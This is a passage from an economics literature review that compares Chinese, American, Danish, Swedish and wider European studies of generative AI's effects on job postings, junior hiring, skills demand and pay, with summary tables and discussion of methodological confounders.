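Several Chinese findings are specific enough to test in other countries:

| Chinese finding | Data needed for a test |
|---|---|
| Employers cut vacancies for beginners in exposed jobs (He and Li) | Monthly postings from well before November 2022, with the experience required and the number of people sought |
| Exposed occupations lose share, while the tasks within them change little (Chen, Fang and colleagues) | Full text of postings from platforms with steady coverage, and exposure scores for local tasks |
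| Firms with more AI ask for more skills (Chen, Sun and Yuan) | Employers' names, a record of the AI they use or buy, and the number of postings each firm places |
| The skill mix changes most at small firms (*Toward Sustainable Workforce Development*) | Several years of postings by the same small firms, with occupations precise enough to hold each firm's job mix fixed |
| State-owned firms keep recruiting for routine jobs (He and Li) | Ownership records, and postings from official recruitment sites as well as commercial ones |

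The test of exposed occupations and tasks would be the easiest to run in India, because Lightcast already has millions of postings from before and after ChatGPT. Chen, Fang and colleagues built their lists from employers' words, and other researchers could repeat the steps in English, Spanish or Portuguese. The test of AI and skills would be harder because the Indian website removed firms' names before sharing its data, so researchers could not match those postings to company accounts or identify which firms are listed.

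Brazil might offer the most informative test of the finding on beginners. Employers there report their formal workers to the government every year. If researchers could link those records to job postings, they could check whether firms that advertise fewer jobs for beginners also employ fewer of them.

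## How the Chinese findings compare with the United States and Europe

In the United States, as in China, job postings for occupations exposed to AI have fallen relative to those for other occupations, and several studies find the largest losses among young or inexperienced workers. American researchers disagree about whether AI is the cause, even when they use the same postings data. A difference between a Chinese and an American result is therefore weak evidence that the two countries differ.

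### American firms before ChatGPT

The older American studies concern AI that sorts and predicts, for example by recognising images or flagging fraud. Acemoglu, Autor, Hazell and Restrepo (2022) used job postings from 2010 to 2018 to identify establishments whose tasks AI could do. According to the summary in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025), these establishments hired less, but the effect on whole occupations and industries was too small to detect. Copestake and colleagues found a similar pattern in India.

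Babina, Fedyk and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion. American firms that invested in AI during the 2010s grew faster in sales and employment, and their workforces became more educated. Both results can be true because measures of exposure and investment identify different firms. An insurer with many claims clerks is exposed to AI even if it employs no one who understands machine learning. Growth in one part of a firm can also offset losses in another. Hampole and colleagues (2025) found that between 2010 and 2023, firms' demand fell for work that AI could do, but firms became more productive and expanded elsewhere, so total headcount changed little.

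The education pattern may be reversed among Chinese listed firms. *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work* (Westby, Modestino and Cheng, 2026) cites a study of 1,300 such firms from 2007 to 2018, which found that those that adopted AI employed more workers without academic training and fewer with it. This could be a real difference between the countries, or it could arise because more of the Chinese firms were manufacturers that used AI in their factories.

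### One source of postings, several answers

Most of the recent American studies use job postings from Lightcast, which collects them from company websites and job boards. Liu, Wang and Yu (2025), in *Labor Demand in the Age of Generative AI*, analysed 285 million of these postings from early 2018 to mid-2025. They scored occupations by how easily AI could substitute for the worker, then compared those above and below the median while holding overall exposure to generative AI similar. After ChatGPT's release, postings in the more replaceable half fell by 12% relative to the rest. The gap grew from 6% in the first year to 18% by the third. It was also wider for jobs that required little experience (20%) and for jobs in administrative support (40%).

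Liberty Street Economics' *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026), by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, finds in Lightcast data that occupations exposed to AI began to fall behind before 2022, with no clear break after ChatGPT's release, and that the gap stopped growing after 2023. If AI were the cause, one would expect the gap to widen as the technology improved.

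Different definitions of exposure may explain part of this. The New York economists count a task as exposed mainly if people already use AI to automate it, and by that measure 40% of American workers are in jobs with no exposure. An occupation that Liu and colleagues place in the more replaceable half could easily fall below the New York economists' cut-off.

*Generative AI and Posted Labor Demand* (Cerina, Nobili and Rosso, 2026) uses 368 million Lightcast postings from 2016 to 2025. It compares occupations within the same metropolitan area, industry and month, which removes the effect of local booms and slumps in particular industries. Postings in the most exposed quarter of occupations fell by about 8.6% after ChatGPT's release, and the researchers consider the effect causal.

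The main rival explanation is interest rates. In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) argue that exposed occupations are common in industries such as finance and information, which suffer when borrowing becomes expensive. Axios' account of their work, *The fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026), notes that the job market for young people began to worsen before ChatGPT was widely available, while the Federal Reserve was raising rates sharply.

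Other evidence makes interest rates a less convincing explanation. *You're (not) Hired*, a US Census Bureau working paper, finds that industries with high AI exposure are not especially sensitive to unexpected changes in monetary policy. It also finds an immediate effect on hiring after ChatGPT's release, although some trends had already shifted around the start of the pandemic.

Total job postings may be too broad a measure to show whether AI changes the kinds of workers firms seek. The San Francisco Fed's *AI Adoption and Firms’ Job-Posting Behavior* reports no reduction in postings at firms or in industries that have adopted more AI. But a bank that advertised for ten fewer analysts and ten more branch staff would have the same total.

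These studies mostly give each occupation a fixed exposure score. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (Wang, Wei and Wang, 2026) instead measures exposure separately for each of 9.4 million Lightcast job postings from January 2021 to June 2025. One language model extracted three to ten tasks from each posting, and another classified each task by whether AI could at least halve the time it took without a loss of quality. Average exposure rose until early 2022, fell during 2023 and then partly recovered. From the third quarter of 2023, changes in which jobs firms advertised accounted for 52% of the decline, changes in the tasks within similar jobs for 39.5%, and the interaction between the two for the rest.

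### Young workers and junior jobs

Payroll records, unlike job postings, show whom firms employ. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP for 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, up to June 2026. They divided occupations into fifths by AI exposure. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment since November 2022 had fallen by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and risen by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others (0.89/1.10 = 0.81).

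The same gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6%.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive facts, not causal estimates. The gap shrinks when they account for the education that occupations require, and some of the divergence predates generative AI. The gap is also larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. Much like Chinese job postings, the sample includes few firms with under ten employees and overrepresents workers in exposed occupations.

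Hosseini and Lichtinger come closer to identifying a cause, because they compare firms that adopt generative AI with firms that do not. They count a firm as an adopter if it has advertised for an "integrator", someone who will build generative AI into its work. By March 2025, 10,433 of the 281,000 firms in their data had done so. These adopters made up only 3.7% of firms but had about 16% of the employees. Using LinkedIn profiles, they found that in the six quarters from the start of 2023, junior employment at adopters fell by about 9% relative to other firms, while senior employment kept rising on its earlier path.

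It may seem odd that juniors lose from a technology that, in experiments, helps inexperienced workers most. Hosseini and Lichtinger explain this with a model in which AI changes the demand for junior work in three ways:

$$\Delta L_J=-\text{automated work}+\text{change on remaining tasks}+\text{work taken over from seniors}$$

Suppose juniors at a law firm do 1,000 hours of work a month, and AI now does 200 of those hours. The juniors become 25% more productive at the remaining tasks, so they finish 800 hours of work in 640. They also take on 60 hours of tasks that seniors used to do. The firm now needs 700 junior hours, although each junior gets more done. The model holds output fixed, so it leaves out the extra staff the firm would need if lower costs brought in more clients.

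AI-exposed tasks became less common in adopters' postings for junior jobs, which fits the first term. There was little sign that juniors were taking over senior work.

The fall began soon after ChatGPT's release, before most firms could have automated much. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped recruiting for jobs they expected AI to do later. If the firms overestimated what AI could do, the decline could be temporary. ShanghaiTech's explanation for China is similar, but neither team can observe what employers expected.

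Studies of postings give a less consistent picture of junior jobs:

- Westby and colleagues found that American vacancies for junior software developers fell by 14–15% relative to senior ones after ChatGPT's release. Mechanical engineering showed no such change.
- Liberty Street Economics found no clear divergence between junior and senior postings in exposed occupations.
- Cerina and colleagues found that junior postings fell more, but the gap opened in 2021–22 and did not change course at the release. Differences in how far jobs suit remote work accounted for it.

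Part of the disagreement may come from different definitions of "junior". Westby and colleagues use the word for jobs that require three years' experience or less. The New York economists use Lightcast's label, which depends on explicit wording about seniority in the advertisement. A posting that requires two years' experience but has no such wording is junior under the first definition and neither junior nor senior under the second.

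### European evidence

Humlum and Vestergaard's *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026) uses Danish survey data that identify which workers used AI. Their latest survey, in late 2024, covered 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, journalists and teachers. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT's release, chatbot users' earnings and hours had not diverged from those of comparable non-users, and the estimates rule out average effects above 2%.

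The content of work changed more. Where employers promoted chatbots, about 17% of users had taken on new tasks because of them, such as checking AI output, compared with 8% of users at other workplaces. Of all users, 85% said they spent the time they saved on other tasks. A study of job postings would miss much of this because these people already had their jobs.

Lodefalk and colleagues (2026), as Hosseini and Lichtinger report, compared occupations within the same Swedish employers. They found that after ChatGPT's release, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed occupations fell by about 5.5% relative to less exposed ones, while employment of those over 50 rose slightly. An article in ProMarket argues that AI has changed who gets hired without reducing employment. It attributes the fall in Sweden's total job postings to monetary policy, because the central bank began raising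 rates in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT appeared.

In *New Technologies and Jobs in Europe*, Albanesi, Dias da Silva and colleagues (2024) studied 16 European countries from 2011 to 2019, before ChatGPT was released. Occupations more exposed to AI gained employment share. Ranking 25 percentiles higher in exposure was associated with a rise in employment share of 2.6% by one measure of exposure and 4.3% by another. The gain came from highly skilled occupations. The researchers do not claim that AI caused it.

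*Complement or substitute?* (Mäkelä, Bone and colleagues, 2024) covers about 30 million job postings from the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand. Companies with more AI jobs also asked more often for skills such as analytical thinking and resilience in their other jobs. In the United States, they asked less often for skills that AI might replace, such as translation and customer service. In the other three countries, there was either no clear difference or a small one in the opposite direction.

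### The studies side by side

| Country | Study | Sample | Measure of AI | Period | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Chen, Sun and Yuan | 14 million postings, listed firms | Stock of AI patent applications | 2018–2022 | More skills listed |
| China | Sun and Lin | A-share firms' postings | Attention to AI in annual reports | 2007–2023 | More AI vacancies |
| China | Liao, Guo and Zhao | Over 550,000 postings, listed firms | Occupation's exposure | 2022 to March 2024 | Higher pay and requirements, no clear change in share of postings |
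| China | He and Li | 7,339 postings | Occupation's exposure | 2022–2023 | Fewer people sought per posting |
| China | *Toward Sustainable Workforce Development* | 67 million postings, firms of all sizes | Similarity of firm's jobs to AI patents | 2019–2024 | Small shift towards routine manual skills |
| China | Chen, Fang and colleagues | 752.6 million postings | Exposure of tasks and requirements | 2022 to mid-2026 | Exposed occupations lose share |
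| US | Acemoglu and colleagues | Postings by establishment | Establishment's exposure | 2010–2018 | Exposed establishments hire less |
| US | Babina, Fedyk and colleagues | Firms' postings and staff résumés | AI staff | 2010s | Adopters grow faster |
| US | Liu and colleagues | 285 million postings | How easily AI replaces the worker | 2018 to mid-2025 | Postings down 12% |
| US | Liberty Street Economics | Lightcast postings | Observed automation of tasks | 2018–2025 | Decline began before ChatGPT |
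| US | Cerina and colleagues | 368 million postings | Observed use of language models | 2016–2025 | Postings down 8.6% |
| US | Wang and colleagues | 9.4 million postings | Exposure of each posting's tasks | 2021 to mid-2025 | Both job mix and job content change |
| US | Westby and colleagues | Software postings | Before and after ChatGPT | Around November 2022 | Junior jobs down 14–15% relative to senior |
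| US | Hosseini and Lichtinger | Staff of 281,000 firms | Postings for AI integrators | 2015–2025 | Junior staff down 9% |
| US | Brynjolfsson and colleagues | 3.5–5 million employees | Occupation's exposure | 2021 to mid-2026 | 19% gap at ages 22–25 |
| Denmark | Humlum and Vestergaard | 25,000 workers surveyed in 2024 | Reported use by workers and employers | To December 2024 | No effect above 2% on pay or hours |
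| Sweden | Lodefalk and colleagues | Postings and official registers | Occupation's exposure | Before and after ChatGPT | 5.5% fall at ages 22–25 |
| 16 European countries | Albanesi and colleagues | Labour force survey | Occupation's exposure | 2011–2019 | Exposed occupations gain share |
| US, UK, Australia, New Zealand | Mäkelä and colleagues | 30 million postings | AI jobs advertised | 2018–2024 | More complementary skills in other jobs |

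Three of these studies have a headline figure of 12%, but they measure different things and the match is a coincidence. Liu and colleagues found that postings fell 12% in the more replaceable half of American occupations. He and Li found that the number of people sought per Chinese advertisement fell 12% for one unit of exposure. Chen, Fang and colleagues found that an exposure score 0.1 higher went with a 12% loss of posting share.

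### Where a comparison is possible

The best-supported finding common to China and the United States is that job postings have weakened for occupations exposed to AI. Chen, Fang and colleagues find this in China from late 2023. Two US studies, by Liu and colleagues and by Cerina and colleagues, find the same pattern. Higher interest rates cannot explain the Chinese decline, because China's central bank cut its benchmark lending rates in 2022 and 2023. But China also had a property slump and weak consumer demand, so AI is not the only possible explanation.

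China and the United States differ most in 2023. ShanghaiTech estimates that AI-exposed occupations gained share in China between early and late 2023. In the United States, these occupations were already falling behind. China's recovery from zero-Covid is one likely reason for the difference.

Chen, Fang and colleagues study nearly the same question as Wang and colleagues: whether employers change which jobs they advertise or what those jobs involve. Both teams find that the mix of jobs matters more. Changes in what the jobs involve account for almost none of the link between exposure and decline in China, but for about two fifths of the fall in average exposure in the United States.

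American employers may have rewritten more jobs, but differences in timing and scoring are also possible reasons for the gap. Much of the American fall took place during 2023, before the Chinese comparison begins. The Chinese researchers gave each item on a fixed list one score, so replacing a task with a near-synonym usually doesn't change the result. The American model scored the tasks in each posting afresh, taking the job title into account, and could score the same task differently in two advertisements.

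Differences in how the studies group jobs probably do not explain why the Chinese figure for job content is smaller than the American one. Wang and colleagues hold occupation, industry and seniority constant, while the Chinese researchers' main calculation holds only occupation constant. A shift from junior to senior accountants therefore counts as a change in job content in the Chinese calculation, but as a change in the mix of jobs in the American one. This should make the Chinese figure for content larger.

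Westby and colleagues found that American employers asked software developers for more experience, as did the Chinese listed firms that Liao and colleagues studied. The American increase occurred mostly within the same job titles. The relative fall in junior vacancies in the United States was concentrated at larger firms, and larger firms in China also raised some requirements more than smaller ones did. But a title such as "software engineer" can cover both junior and senior jobs, so the American averages, like the Chinese ones, could have risen simply because firms stopped advertising junior posts.

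Beginners also fared badly in He and Li's Chinese sample, where the cuts fell on jobs asking for less than a year's experience. Liu and colleagues' result for jobs that need little experience is in the same direction. The sizes of the two effects cannot be compared, because one team counted people sought per advertisement and the other counted advertisements.

The study by Mäkelä and colleagues is the closest match for Chen, Sun and Yuan's work on skills. Both studies find that companies with more AI ask for more skills of some kind. Mäkelä and colleagues measure the share of postings that mention a type of skill, so extra copies of an advertisement do not raise their result as they can in the Chinese study, although longer advertisements still could. They also accept that their result may reflect differences between kinds of company. Both findings are correlations that share this weakness,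 so their agreement adds only a little support.

Advertised pay rose in exposed occupations in the two national Chinese studies, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues find little adjustment in American base pay and Humlum and Vestergaard find none in Danish earnings. These results are not directly comparable, because the Chinese figures are pay offers to new recruits and the others mostly reflect people who already have jobs.

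Several results cannot be compared directly across regions. None of the American or European studies here relates a firm's AI patents to the skills it requests, or measures de-coring. No Chinese study tracks payroll records by age, so there is no Chinese figure to compare with the 19% gap among young Americans. The European gains were in employment from 2011 to 2019 and involved an earlier kind of AI, while the Chinese declines were in job postings after ChatGPT's release.

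### Institutions

In the United States, where dismissal is cheap, both Brynjolfsson and colleagues and Hosseini and Lichtinger find that the decline in young or junior employment came mainly from reduced hiring. Junior staff at AI-adopting firms even became less likely to leave. This weakens the plausible explanation that firms in China cut recruitment before staff because dismissal is costly there, since firms under very different laws evidently also find it attractive not to replace people who leave.

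Law could still affect the size of the change. Albanesi and colleagues found that the link between exposure and employment varied between European countries, and that the variation seemed related to employment protection and competition, as well as to education and how fast technology spread. Because the 16 countries differ in all these ways at once, it is hard to tell which one matters.

Within Denmark, teachers bargain over pay collectively, while software developers and marketing staff negotiate individually. Humlum and Vestergaard found no significant effect of AI on earnings in either setting, though their estimates for single occupations are imprecise. The contrast that He and Li found between private and state-owned firms suggests that state ownership is the Chinese institution most likely to matter.

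### The timing of AI's spread

Americans could use ChatGPT from the day of its release, while the Chinese public had to wait until August 2023 for Ernie Bot. By August 2025, more than half of working-age Americans had used generative AI, according to FEDS Notes (2026). If later access explained the differences, Chinese results should resemble American ones from about a year earlier.

Liu and colleagues' gap and ShanghaiTech's estimated shortfall both started small. The gap kept widening, whereas the shortfall jumped in early 2025 and had nearly halved a year later. A late start could explain ShanghaiTech's small first estimate, but not the jump and partial recovery.

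The comparison also depends on when each study's data end. The data of Liao and colleagues and of He and Li end only months after Chinese chatbots opened to the public. The American gap for young workers grew by four points between July 2025 and June 2026 alone. The early Chinese results therefore do not show that China was less affected.

### How a method can look like a country

Findings from Denmark and the United States seem to differ sharply. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report a 19% gap among young Americans, while Humlum and Vestergaard find no effect of chatbots on early-career jobs in Denmark. Institutions and the spread of AI are unlikely to explain the difference, because hiring and dismissing workers costs Danish firms about as much as American ones, and Danish workers have taken up chatbots at a similar rate.

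However, the American team compares occupations, while the Danish team compares workplaces that encourage chatbots with those that do not. The invented figures below describe young workers in one country.

| Group | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed occupations, workplaces that encourage chatbots | 100 | 90 |
| Exposed occupations, other workplaces | 100 | 90 |
| Less exposed occupations | 100 | 110 |

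A researcher who compares occupations finds a shortfall of 18% (90/110 = 0.82), while one who compares workplaces within the exposed occupations finds no effect. If the first result came from the United States and the second from Denmark, a reader might conclude that AI harms young Americans but not young Danes.

Humlum and Vestergaard find that early-career employment in Denmark has also fallen in several exposed occupations, including software development and customer support. However, the decline is no steeper at workplaces that encourage chatbot use than at others. About 43% of workplaces encourage it, and the estimates rule out a fall of more than about 0.33 percentage points in their early-career share relative to other workplaces. This encouragement could therefore explain at most 0.14 points (0.43 × 0.33) of a national fall of about 0.6 points.

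This does not rule out AI as a cause of the rest. Firms that had not yet adopted chatbots may have stopped recruiting because they expected to need fewer people. About 40% of workers had also used chatbots at workplaces that did not promote them, which makes the comparison less clear. But a general slump in office recruitment would produce the same pattern, and the American comparison of occupations cannot rule that out either.

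Hosseini and Lichtinger compare adopting firms with others in the United States and find a fall in junior jobs, while the Danish team finds none. This may be because the two studies define adopters differently, rather than because the countries differ. Hosseini and Lichtinger count the 3.7% of firms that advertised for someone to build AI into their work, while the Danish team counts any workplace that encourages its staff to use a chatbot. A firm that recruits an engineer to automate customer service has probably gone much further in adopting AI than one that tells its staff they may use ChatGPT.

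The Chinese studies of exposed occupations should be compared with American studies of the same kind, not with the Danish results, because none of the Chinese posting studies has the records of workplace AI use that a counterpart to the Danish study would need.
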